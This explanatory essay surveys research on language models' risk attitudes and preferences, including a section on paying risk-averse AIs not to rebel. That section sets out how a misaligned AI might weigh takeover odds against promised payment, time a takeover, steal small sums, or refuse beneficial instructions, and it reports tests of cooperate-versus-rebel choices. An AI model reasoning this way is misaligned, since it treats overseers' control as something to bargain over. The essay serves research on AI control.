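The paper proposes that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate. An investment assistant, for example, might follow the standards of a good financial adviser, who explains the risks and doesn't take advantage of a client's urge to gamble. The paper accepts learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

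Probably the best defence of preferences is to give up the complete utility function and keep the comparisons that people agree on. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) note that majority votes can produce cyclic rankings, so a society can't be expected to rank every option. It may still agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. They call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never contradict these comparisons. Rights are a common way of recording such agreements, since they protect certain things and leave the rest open.

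This answers the objection about values that people can't compare. It also partly answers the objection about unacceptable wants, because most people agree that a user's wish to hurt somebody should not count. It doesn't help when nearly everyone prefers something unjust, or when preferences change.

Standards for a role don't remove the need to learn what people want either. People who negotiate a standard are saying which rules they would prefer to live under, though perhaps more carefully than someone rating answers. A good financial adviser also has to find out what the client wants. If the client has chosen both A and D, the standard might require the adviser to explain the conflict and then respect the client's decision. The adviser would still have to judge whether the client had understood the explanation.

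## Twenty language models and 360 people choosing between gambles

The machine in an assistance game maximises expected utility by definition. Developers train a language model, by contrast, to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly, and often to solve problems with checkable answers. None of this training requires the model to maximise expected utility, so only experiments can show whether its choices fit the rule.

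Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. Seven were widely used models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek R1. Another seven were versions of the open models Qwen and Olmo 3, and six were snapshots of Olmo 3 partway through its training. Some of the 20 are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The others are conversational models, which usually answer straight away.

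### Three pairs of gambles

Every question used one of three pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Half of the questions involved gains and half involved losses. Some questions stated the odds. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, which the researchers had drawn at random using the same odds. The researchers asked the models for only a choice, a choice with a one-sentence explanation, or a choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Counting both orders of the options, there were 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times. Each person answered six questions.

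The benchmark was an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the better average payoff. It chooses A, A and B when the amounts are gains, and B, B and A when they are losses. For each question, Ge and colleagues calculated how often a model chose a given option. They then correlated these shares with the benchmark's choices, where a correlation of 1 means that the two rose and fell exactly together.

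| | Correlation with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.86 to 1 |
| GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

None of these seven models chose much like the people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

Ge and colleagues think the figure of 0.14 is probably so low because they selected gambles that bring out human departures from expected utility, so it is weak evidence of how people choose in general. They changed the classic numbers to make it less likely that models had memorised the questions, but the first pair is still Kahneman and Tversky's from 1979 with both prizes divided by 25. The figure also describes the group as a whole, not each person. If half of the people were firmly cautious and half firmly bold, the shares would stay near 50% and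 the group would look undecided.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much a model's choices change with the benchmark's. A model that chose an option 51% of the time when the benchmark chose it, and 49% of the time otherwise, would have a correlation of 1.

### Average money is a stricter standard than expected utility

An agent can maximise expected utility perfectly and still disagree with the benchmark, because the benchmark is risk-neutral and expected utility theory allows risk aversion. For example, an agent that maximises expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion and a coefficient r of 0.0003 values an 80% chance of $5,000 at about $3,238, so it prefers a sure $3,500. It agrees with the benchmark on five of the six questions with stated odds, which gives a correlation of about 0.7. If r is 0.01, the agent also prefers a 34% chance of $96 to a 33% chance of $100, and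 the correlation falls below 0.5, as it does for the conversational models.

No set of answers to these six questions can violate expected utility. The three pairs share no prize except $0, so any combination of answers fits some utility function that rises with money. For example, preferring a 10% chance of $7 to a 20% chance of $4 is consistent with expected utility if the person values $7 more than twice as much as $4. An experimenter needs two linked pairs of gambles, like Allais's, to detect a violation of independence.

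A choice that changes when the same two options swap places counts against expected utility. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. People were much closer to the reasoning models.

The results for gains and losses are harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if, like the benchmark, it reverses its choice when gains become losses. The agent with an r of 0.0003 takes the sure gain of $3,500. It also accepts the sure loss of $3,500, because the alternative is worse on average and riskier. It therefore gets the lowest possible consistency score for this pair, although there is nothing wrong with its choices. The conversational models scored much lower on this measure than people did, but caution may explain some of the gap. The disease problem was a cleaner test, because both wordings described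 the same deaths.

### Past payoffs, explanations and training

When the questions listed past payoffs instead of odds, the four conversational models became much less like the benchmark and more like the people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 changed little and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, but most of the open reasoning models changed a lot. The people's choices moved towards the benchmark.

Random payoffs can mislead any agent that relies on them. In the first pair, the option with the lower true average will have the higher average in the sample almost half the time with 20 draws from each option, and nearly as often with 100. But unlucky draws can't explain why the same lists affected some models much more than others. The length of the lists doesn't explain this either, since many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

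Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most conversational models closer to the benchmark, while asking for mathematics often undid some of the improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the benchmark with either request. The experiment didn't control whether a model explained before or after choosing, and an explanation given after the choice can't have influenced it.

Ge and colleagues think that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the reasoning models and the conversational ones. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the other reasoning models, while the ordinary version behaved like the other conversational models. In Olmo 3, the later stages of training had no systematic effect, which suggests that the difference arises in the first round of fine-tuning. Room to calculate probably matters too, because a model that must answer immediately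 can't write out steps such as multiplying 0.8 by 5,000.

The researchers also fitted prospect theory to the choices, but three pairs of gambles are too few to determine its curves. Two versions of the theory had the same average squared error for people's choices. In one, the value people place on money had an exponent of 0.87, which is nearly a straight line. In the other it was 0.04, so that doubling a prize adds only 3% to its value. For GPT-5.1, the first version gave an exponent of 0.87 with a 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which doesn't contain the estimate.

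### Turning the reasoning on and off

Testing the same model with and without written reasoning allows a cleaner comparison. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choices by several families of models satisfied the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They did so more often with reasoning on. The researchers considered the models so unreliable without reasoning that they dropped that setting from their later analysis of preferences.

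They then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. With reasoning on, it switched sharply from choosing a sure amount to choosing a gamble once the gamble's average payoff was larger. It also used probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little sign of loss aversion, so by these measures it was close to risk-neutral.

But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one, while the people Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested had only a mild preference for the known chance. An agent that cares only about averages has no reason to prefer the known chance unless it expects the unknown one to be below 50%. A model with that belief could choose the known chance every time and still maximise expected utility. Ellsberg ruled out this explanation by adding a second bet that would win whenever the first lost.

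The model's attitude to risk was also easy to change. When prompted to feel mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds. Prompts that described anger made it accept gambles that were worse on average than the sure amount. A developer who measures a model's attitude to risk with a neutral prompt can't assume it will stay the same in a conversation with a frightened customer.

### Preferences in a single token

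In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by contrast, Buchanan and Foster (2026) did not let models reason before answering. Each of 12 models had to choose between investment portfolios by producing a single token, the unit of text a model adds at each step. The open models were Qwen 3 (8B and 14B), Gemma 2, Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Ministral 3. The closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

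At each step a language model gives every possible token a score u, and picks a token with a probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. This is the noisy-choice model with 1/τ in place of β. For a person, economists have to estimate utilities from choices. For an open model, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores for "A" and "B" directly, then test whether they behave like utilities:

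| Test | What a model should do | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Avoid circles among three portfolios | 0.857 to 1 |
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0 to 0.836 |
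| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001 on reflexivity. A model with that score gives one label about 99.95% of the probability when offered two identical portfolios. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but the label can decide the choice when they are nearly equally good. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 on the last test corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds between two portfolios after a worse third one is added. A change that size would not alter the choice if the odds were already a thousand to one.

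The high scores for monotonicity, continuity and transitivity were calculated after averaging over both orders of the options, which removes the effect of position. A user who asks only once doesn't get that correction. None of the six tests checks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing each of two gambles with a third, not adding a third option to a menu. A model could therefore pass all six tests and still make Allais's choices, which violate that axiom.

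Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much return each model would give up to avoid risk. If a portfolio has an average return of μ percent and a standard deviation of σ, they take its value to be

V = μ − b × (σ² + μ²)

where a positive b means risk aversion. All 12 models had a positive b, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Consider one portfolio with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30, and another with 6% and 10. An investor prefers the first if b is below 0.0046, so Qwen 3 8B should choose the first and Ministral 3 the second. A customer could end up with a different portfolio just by using a different company's model.

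The reasoning models in the study by Ge and colleagues were nearly risk-neutral, while all of these models were risk-averse. One reason may be that these models answered without writing out their reasoning. Another may be that they were asked about investing, where the usual advice is to be cautious, whereas a bare gamble looks like an arithmetic problem.

### Drones, patients and portfolios

If a model's caution depends so much on the question, it may not carry over from one job to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 with 100 people on three simulated tasks: steering a drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and dividing money between safe and volatile assets.

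In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed the resulting decision on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. Comparing decisions made at the same danger rating is meant to separate willingness to take risks from failure to notice them. This comparison is less reliable for the drone task, because the rating came after the flight and could reflect how it had gone.

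Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two rankings, which could be chance. Leaving out a model because it doesn't fit is dubious, but random rankings would agree this well less than once in 2,000 times, even after dropping whichever model most improved the agreement.

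How strongly the models reacted to a rise in the danger rating varied from task to task. So a hospital that knows a model is more cautious with money than other models can expect it to be more cautious with patients too, but can't predict from this how the model will respond as a patient gets worse.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did. They suggest that training on human ratings averages away the extremes. That may be true, but a sample of six will usually cover a narrower range than a sample of a hundred even without that effect.

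### Bids for the St Petersburg game

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, whose average payoff has no limit. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, all from April 2026, and the others included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers switched off written reasoning in most of the 28. Stronger models have come out since, so the results may be out of date for the best systems.

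Of the 28 models, 26 gave a finite bid at a temperature of 0.7, and the median was $10. At a temperature of 0, the number fell to 25 and the median was $20. These bids are sensible, since a player with log utility and $1,000 would pay about $10.95, and a much richer one would pay nearly $20.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its average payoff to $21. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the models now bid $21. But the limited game is worse than the original, since it pays the same if heads comes up within 20 tosses and less if it doesn't. At least 11 models must have bid $10 or less for the original game and about $21 for the limited one. No utility function that rises with money fits those two bids, so these models clearly violated the rule, unlike in the study by Ge and colleagues.

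The models probably used a different method for each question. They could calculate the average for the limited game, so they reported it. The original game has no average they could calculate, so they gave a small number like those in the many published discussions of the paradox.

In another version, the player had $10,000 and would play 100 times, at the same price each time. About half of the models bid $100 a game, the most the player could afford. At that price the player would lose most of the money more than nine times out of ten, so a model that had seemed cautious when bidding on one game could still risk the full $10,000 over 100 games.

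Huang and colleagues mainly asked whether the models reason like people. They classified each model's answers to the changed versions of the game by comparing them with patterns from earlier research, and did not give the same questions to people. Telling the models to imagine being human made 23 of 112 sets of answers more human-like by this standard and left 73 in the same class.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

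An AI system may also have to choose between outcomes that, unlike money, have no obvious scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 18 open and five closed models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

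Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of an outcome as varying from one answer to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the answers. It doesn't need all of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs, because the procedure keeps choosing the pairs likely to be most informative.

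Larger models gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

The distance between two outcomes' utilities here comes from how reliably the model picks one outcome over the other. These are not yet the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which come from choices between gambles, as the traveller's utility for Bangkok came from gambles between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Utilities measured by reliability can predict choices between sure outcomes without predicting choices between gambles. The method also averages over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Forced choices also hide any pairs that the model can't compare, as they do with human raters.

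### Good predictions and reversed preferences

Researchers can test a fitted utility function on choices they left out when fitting it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used Mazeika and colleagues' method on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices.

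This is impressive, but the left-out choices were about the same outcomes as the rest. To test slightly better and worse outcomes, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, had another model write six new versions of each of 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. They then compared each original and its six new versions with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers a statement to an alternative should also prefer a better version of that statement to the same alternative.

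The test requires that, for each unrelated statement, the share of times a model chooses the rewritten statement never falls as the versions improve. Across 16 models and settings, this held in 59.5% of cases on average. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 without fine-tuning, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The other models were three sizes of GPT-5.4, Nemotron 3 Super, two small Mistral models and Llama 3.1 8B.

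The models did distinguish better versions from worse ones, choosing the better of two versions of the same statement 97.3% of the time. A version's position on the scale, together with the statement it faced, also predicted held-out choices well. Given one case where the model chose the rewritten statement and one where it didn't, the prediction was higher for the first 91.8% of the time.

So a model's choices can be highly predictable and still contain many small reversals. How serious a reversal is depends on its size. A model that chooses one version ten times out of 20 and the next, improved version nine times fails the test, although the difference may be noise. A model whose share never changes passes. This may partly explain Claude Opus 4.6's high score, because its average shares stayed notably flat as the versions improved.

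Larger models were not always more consistent. Without reasoning, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.1% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. With reasoning, these rates rose to 74.3% and 58.6%, and the smallest version's rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super less, and it lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Whether a model works for what it prefers

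Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models also try harder for the outcomes they rank highly. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told the models that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a certain cause, such as saving a number of lives in a particular country. Other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which cause was attached.

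| Difference between the two prompts | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Cause the model ranks high or low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Role of a "world-class" or a "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

Causes that the model ranked high didn't clearly improve the writing, even compared with no cause, although the models wrote better when told to try hard. Equal effort for two good causes could be consistent with a model's utilities, because an agent that loses nothing by writing well should do its best for any cause that is better than nothing. But that wouldn't explain why the models didn't write better for a good cause than for no cause.

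The models did write worse texts for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because training had probably taught the models to avoid them, so the effect may come from that training rather than from a general tendency to work towards preferred outcomes. They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused. The fitted utilities may therefore be a fair guide to what a model will choose or recommend but a poor guide to how hard it will work.

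### A measure of how closely a model follows the rule

In most of these experiments, choices fall between perfect maximisation and randomness. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) proposes a number, α, to measure where an agent falls in that range. It plays the same role as β in the noisy-choice model, with each option scored by its expected utility, which is calculated from the agent's own beliefs and utilities and put on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher α is, the more closely the agent follows the expected-utility rule.

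Helzner tried the measure on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using decisions about investigating insurance claims and bets on Ellsberg-style urns. For GPT-4o on the urns, α fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at a temperature of 1.5. If two bets differed in expected utility by 0.02, GPT-4o would choose the better one 90% of the time at the lower temperature and 74% at the higher. For Claude on the same task, α varied between 53 and 85 with no clear trend.

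Helzner warns against concluding that GPT-4o was more rational than Claude at a temperature of 0, where Claude's α was 85. As with β, choices reveal only the product of α and the gap in expected utility, so an α of 100 with gaps of 0.02 produces the same behaviour as an α of 20 with gaps of 0.1. The gaps depend on the options in the experiment and on the beliefs and utilities that the statistical model assigns to the agent, and the data hardly constrain those beliefs and utilities. The two language models also did not face quite the same problems, because each wrote its own assessment of every claim or bet, and the analysis used these texts to estimate its beliefs.

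The measure is therefore suited to comparing one model under different conditions on the same task, such as GPT-4o at different temperatures. Even then, a change may be too small to detect. On the insurance claims, for example, a trend in Claude's α would have been reliably detectable only if α had fallen by about half as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.

α also cannot show whether a model avoids ambiguity. A model that always avoided the ambiguous urns could still have a high α, because the analysis could treat it as believing that bets on those urns usually lose.

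## Training AI agents to be risk-averse: whose attitude to risk should an AI have?

An AI system may be more or less cautious than the person who relies on it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, describes a patient whose mammogram was clear apart from a minor problem with the image. A needle biopsy found no cancer, but the image was still a little fuzzy, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient got a second medical opinion, declined the surgery, and was still free of cancer twenty-five years later.

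The recommendation combined facts with an attitude to risk. The facts included the chance that the patient had cancer and the chance of an infection after surgery, both of which doctors can in principle check. The attitude determines how small a chance of cancer justifies an operation, and Paté-Cornell argues that no attitude is right for everybody. The patient disagreed with the system about both the facts and the attitude. The system apparently relied on the risk to the general population, whereas she knew her own health and her family's medical history, and she was also less cautious.

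Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the surgery is as bad for the patient as losing one month of healthy life, and an undetected cancer is as bad as losing 120 months. A patient who counts every month equally should have the surgery if the chance of cancer is above 1 in 120, or 0.83%. A system with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and a coefficient of 0.02 per month would recommend it above 0.2%. If the chance is 0.5%, they disagree even though they accept the same facts. If the patient's family history lowers the chance to 0.1%, even the cautious system should advise against surgery. A patient who sees only the recommendation can't tell whether she and the system disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

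Paté-Cornell writes that the patient's decision turned out to be right, but one good outcome can't prove that. With a 0.5% chance of cancer, 199 out of 200 patients who declined would stay healthy whether or not declining was wise. The records of many similar patients could show whether the system estimated the chance of cancer correctly, but not how much surgery a patient should accept to avoid a small chance of losing ten years.

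### Whose attitude to follow

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, think that whose attitude to risk an AI should have depends on what the AI is for. An assistant that arranges meetings and writes emails in its user's name is a proxy. Other people will treat its choices as the user's own, so it should take the risks the user would take. Other systems are tools for getting a result, and their developers may set or limit the systems' attitude to risk to get good results.

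Even a proxy can find its user's attitude to risk hard to follow, because a user's attitudes can conflict. Somebody who hates to see their savings fall might choose safe deposits over shares every year and retire with much less money, but they may also be anxious about being poor in retirement. An adviser could show them the likely range of savings at retirement and use the attitude they endorse after thinking about it. This is probably the best standard for large decisions that mainly affect the user, but it takes time, and some people's answers will depend on how the adviser words the question.

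It also matters why people are cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins, leaving the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If the client was cautious only as a strategy for having enough money, they have lost nothing, but if they mind the risk itself, they have lost something even though the bet paid off. In the first case an AI could use a different strategy from the client's, but in the second it should defer to the client's caution.

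The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2017 that an agent choosing for several people, or for someone whose attitude to risk it doesn't know, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. The patient's case shows the drawback of such a default, since the system's caution would have put her through surgery that she had reasons to refuse. Developers may also create a cautious default without meaning to. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025) and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score reduced a model's willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%.

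An agent that makes many small decisions has good reason to be risk-neutral, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over thousands of purchases. If it copied its user's caution about each purchase, it would repeat the mistake of the insurance customers who pay too much for a low deductible.

### When other people bear the loss, or many copies choose

Some drivers are happy to go 30 mph over the speed limit and cut across lanes of traffic. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a self-driving car to copy such a driver's attitude to risk. Asking the driver to reflect doesn't solve the problem, because they might still endorse their driving. Making the car risk-neutral isn't enough either, since a choice with a good average outcome can still impose large losses on people who gain nothing from it.

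A cautious default does better here, but the designer has to decide whom to be cautious about. According to Paté-Cornell, most accidents involving self-driving cars in mixed traffic happen when an ordinary car hits one from behind. A self-driving car that braked at every doubt might protect the people in front of it but endanger those behind. She imagines a knob that lets passengers set how cautious the car is, but points out that a crash at a bold setting might raise liability issues. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* likewise describes "responsibility gaps", in which nobody is accountable for the harm an AI does. One solution is to let passengers choose only within a range acceptable to everyone else on the road.

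When many copies of one model are offered the same bet, whether they should accept may depend on whether the gains and losses are shared. Suppose 10,000 copies of an investment assistant each serve one customer, and each can take an even chance of winning $300 or losing $200. If the results are independent, the accounts together will gain about $500,000, almost certainly within $75,000 of that. A company that owned all the accounts should accept the bets. But if the accounts belong to separate customers, about 5,000 of them will lose $200 each, and the winners won't repay them.

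If all the copies bet on the same event, the customers together either win $3 million or lose $2 million. Each customer still faces the same gamble as before, so the developer can't detect the difference with any of the standards based on a single user's attitude to risk, and has to consider all the copies together.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

An AI may also have an attitude to risking its own resources. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI agents to be risk-averse about the money, computing power and other resources they control. This is meant to limit the damage if an AI turns out to be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Companies would pay such an AI to cooperate and, after some vetting, let it spend the money on its goals.

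If the AI were risk-neutral and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the company would have to offer it more than half the universe. A risk-averse AI would accept far less. Suppose its utility for wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of a utility of almost 1 and otherwise ends up with nothing, so its expected utility is at most 0.5. If it cooperates, suppose it sees only a 51% chance that the company will keep its promise to pay x dollars. Its expected utility is then 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is above 0.5 if x is at least $394. In general, if the AI thinks it has a chance p of receiving the payment and a chance q of winning a rebellion, the payment has to be more than

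(1/α) × ln(p / (p − q))

where α is the coefficient of risk aversion, here 0.01. With q at 50%, a payment of about $179 is enough if p is 60%, and about $81 is enough if p is 90%.

The $394 is the present value of all future pay. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens or even thousands of times more, in case the company has misjudged the AI. The plan could also work with a much less cautious AI. With an α of 0.000001, the payment would be 10,000 times larger, or about $1,000 a day, which is still less than they expect a day of superintelligent work to be worth.

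### Why they favour CARA

Because constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility has an upper limit, a small chance of a prize, however large, can't outweigh a good enough chance of modest pay. The agent's choices also don't depend on its wealth, so it doesn't take more risk as it gets richer, and the developer can train it without knowing how rich it thinks it is.

Thornley and MacAskill also expect an agent with CARA preferences to keep them after reflecting on them. These preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on the agent. Repeating a gamble gives the agent no reason to be bolder, because its certainty equivalents for independent gambles add up. An agent with an α of 0.01 values an even chance of winning $300 or losing $200 at −$131, so it values 10,000 independent gambles of this kind at about −$1.3 million, even though together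 they are almost certain to make a profit of about $500,000.

Caution about risk is useful in an AI that might consider rebelling, but it would be a bad way to manage a customer's money. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want the caution to apply only to the AI's own resources. Just as hedge funds design bonuses so that cautious traders take risks with the fund's money, a company could design the AI's pay to produce whatever attitude to risk the customer wants. For example, it could pay a fixed bonus with a probability that rises in proportion to the customer's profit. The AI would then do best by maximising the average profit, however cautious it was about its own money.

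### What could go wrong

If α is too high, small thefts become attractive. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With an α of 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09. With an α of 0.10, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so the AI steals.

Because CARA utility has no lower limit, an AI with an α of 0.01 would also turn down a near-certain fortune of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse very beneficial instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They advise against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

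The plan fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the company is to pay, because no offer would be large enough. A company can earn trust by keeping its promises over a long period, but every fake offer from a tester or user weakens that trust. An outsider could also exploit the AI's caution. The AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the universe from somebody else, but an outsider it trusted more than its developer could hire it for just as little.

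In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argued that a cautious AI might wait until a takeover was more likely to succeed. A bolder AI might try too early and fail, which would give people much stronger evidence of the danger than a deal would. Thornley replied that an AI would probably try only if it had more than a 1% chance of success, which is a lot to risk for evidence. Developers could instead give a cautious AI some money, promise that it will face no consequences, and instruct it to donate the money to a particular charity. Spending it on anything else would reveal the AI's goals. The critic still thought a failed takeover would be stronger evidence, but agreed that risk-averse AIs would probably be better overall than risk-neutral ones.

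Another critic objected that an AI with good goals sometimes has to take risks to acquire resources, for instance to help coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The critic also warned that a company paying for work gets only the quality it can measure, which is a problem for safety research. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for such research later, when people can judge it better. In their example, delaying the payment by five years raises it from $394 to about $633.

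### Caution learned on small sums

Developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Their target was a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 per dollar. It values an even chance of $100 or nothing at

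−100 × ln(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5) = $38

so it prefers a sure $40. But it isn't afraid of every gamble, and would take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

The researchers trained the model on prizes of up to $100 and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question included a "cooperate" option, which the target agent would choose, and a "rebel" option with a higher average payoff.

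| Training | What the model learned from | Chose "cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but with 300 questions in which the best options are tied | about 70% |
| DPO | 600 pairs of cautious and risk-neutral answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | No retraining; a cautious direction added to the model's internal activity | 39% |

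Similar effects appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. A reward model, which only scores answers, rated reasoning with the right amount of caution above reasoning with too little or too much in 99.6% of pairs. It seems to be easier for a model to recognise the right amount of caution than to act on it.

A cooperation rate of 70% is a large improvement on 2%, but it is far too low for a safety measure. If the failures were independent, the model would cooperate ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe.

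The best method may depend on the task. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that DPO was consistently better than supervised fine-tuning at giving models a chosen utility function, whereas supervised fine-tuning did better here. In that study, prompt instructions mostly failed to maintain the new risk attitude on unfamiliar questions.

Some of the test questions also show how extreme the target agent's aversion to risk is. In one, an agent with $70,000 must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses everything if its gamble fails. The second gamble has an average payoff almost 50 times as large, and many people would take it. The target agent takes the first, because when it could lose $70,000, its expected utility depends almost entirely on the chance of that loss. A model could therefore answer this question correctly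 by always choosing the smaller chance of ruin, without having learned the utility function.

### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the attitude in words instead of training on worked gambles. They wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", each a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements. One statement is that the model is risk-averse but not timid. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as a teacher. A second copy, without the constitution, responded to open-ended situations drawn from a set of 960, and training moved its responses towards those the teacher would have given. None of these situations was a two-option menu with numerical odds like those in the test.

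With the constitution in the prompt, all four models became cautious. Training them to be cautious was harder. Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B became almost as cautious as their teachers, while Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B improved less and then levelled off. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. Statements about what the model is like worked better than rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

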